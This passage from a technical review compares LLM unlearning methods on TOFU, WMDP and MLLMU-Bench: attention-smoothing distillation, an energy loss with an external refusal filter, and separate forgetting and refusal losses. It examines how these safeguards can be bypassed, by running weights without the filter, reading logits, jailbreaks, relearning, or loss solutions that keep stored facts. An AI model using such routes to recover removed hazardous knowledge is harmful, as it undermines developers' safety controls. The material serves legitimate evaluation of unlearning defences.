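$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\tau\sqrt d}\right)V$$

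where $d$ is the length of each key. Normally $\tau$ is 1. Raising it spreads attention more evenly over the earlier tokens. Zare Zade and colleagues found that this makes factual words much harder for the model to predict but has less effect on grammatical words such as "is" and "the". A moderate value, such as the 2.3 they used for TOFU's 10-author task, therefore gives fluent text with much weaker recall of facts. They trained the model to match this smoothed copy's next-token probabilities on the forget set.

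Smoothing alone doesn't teach a model to refuse, so IDK fine-tuning with the answer-preservation loss was added. The table gives the forget efficacy scores on TOFU.

| Authors to forget | IDK fine-tuning alone | Smoothing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement over IDK fine-tuning comes from smoothing. Adding refusals to smoothing raised the score on the two larger tasks but lowered it slightly on the smallest.

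The scoring method helps explain the gain. Forget efficacy here is a harmonic mean of five scores, so one low score has a large effect. If four scores are 0.95 and the fifth is 0.3, the mean is 0.66, and raising the fifth to 0.8 brings the mean to 0.92. IDK fine-tuning does poorly on the probability of the true answer's later words because its training examples never include them. Smoothing trains on every word of the true answer, so it can correct that weakness.

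Zare Zade and colleagues didn't test whether the combination removes knowledge, and even a perfect match with the smoothed copy wouldn't guarantee that it does. The copy has the same weights as the original model, and setting $\tau$ back to 1 restores everything it knew. A student could match the copy exactly, and so minimize the forget loss, by dividing its query weights by $\tau$, which would leave every stored fact in place. The retain loss discourages that particular solution, since it would also blur attention on all other text.

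### A refusal from outside the model

*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) trains the model to forget and leaves the refusal to a separate program. Its training relies on a quantity called free energy, calculated from the logits $z_k$ at each token position:

$$E = -T\log\sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

The constant $T$ is a temperature. High logits give low energy, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model has a confident answer. They interpret high energy as a sign that it is choosing words more or less at random. With $m_F$ and $m_R$ as limits, and sums over the token positions in each answer, the energy loss is

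$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_F\Big[\sum_t \max(0,\, m_F - E_t)^2\Big] + \mathbb{E}_R\Big[\sum_t \max(0,\, E_t - m_R)^2\Big]$$

The first term penalizes energy that is too low on the forget set, and the second penalizes energy that is too high on the retain set. $m_F$ is calculated from the lower half of the original model's logits and $m_R$ from the upper half. Training also includes the ordinary retain loss.

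When the trained model writes a reply, the program averages the highest energies in it. If the average exceeds a threshold, the program replaces the reply with a stock refusal. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the program.

Energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Subtracting the same number $b$ from every logit raises the energy by $b$ but leaves every probability unchanged. A model could therefore satisfy the forget term while predicting the same words as before.

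The training did change the model's predictions. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, Zephyr's accuracy fell from 64.6 to 25.7 per cent, close to guessing, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5 to 52.6 per cent. On TOFU, the model also scored well on measures based on the probability of the true answer, which the refusal program can't affect.

The researchers describe the loss of performance as minimal in all their robustness tests, even after relearning, which did the most damage. These tests give better evidence about whether the knowledge was removed than a refusal rate does, though some of it may have survived.

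With Llama-3.1-8B, the program flagged all of TOFU's forget-set questions, even under jailbreaks. But because the energies separate these questions so clearly, anyone who can see the model's logits can calculate them and identify the forgotten material.

### Separate losses for forgetting and refusing

Chen and colleagues' method trains the model to forget and to refuse at the same time, using separate losses. They tested it on MLLMU-Bench, which contains photographs and biographies of fictitious people.

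The forgetting loss applies NPO's formula token by token to only the words that state the fact. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", those words are "Jasper Norwood".

The refusal loss trains the model on replies it writes itself. At each position in a reply, the model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the original model with a prompt stating that the information is unavailable.

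This can backfire if the model has already written "Jasper", because the teacher then tends to continue with "Norwood" despite its instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore set the teacher's probability for the forgotten words to zero and rescale its other probabilities before the model learns from them. A third loss preserves the answers to retain-set questions, using a teacher that has the correct answer in its prompt.

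GPT-4o-mini scored Qwen3-VL-8B's responses 4.42 out of 5 for saying that the information was unavailable and not guessing, compared with 1.09 when the model was trained without the refusal loss. The model trained with the full method wrongly refused 1.2 per cent of retain-set questions, but without the third loss it refused all of them.

In Chen and colleagues' forced-choice test, accuracy fell substantially only when training used both the forgetting loss and the refusal loss. The effect of removing the forgotten words from the teacher's predictions is less certain. Accuracy was 15.8 per cent with that step and 21.7 per cent without it, a difference of seven questions out of 120. Both figures are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

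They then tried to recover the answers with paraphrases, random prefixes, jailbreaks and replies that already began with the answer. None of these raised accuracy, but they all changed only the prompt, not the weights, so further training might still recover the answers.

Results on the benchmark's separate test set give more reason for doubt. After unlearning, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell from 61.7 to 5.0 per cent on the forget set, but only from 60.8 to 40.0 per cent on the test set. On open questions, word overlap with the true answers fell from 0.61 to 0.08 on the forget set, but only from 0.35 to 0.33 on the test set. The model evidently refused much less often on the test set, and its multiple-choice accuracy there was well above chance.
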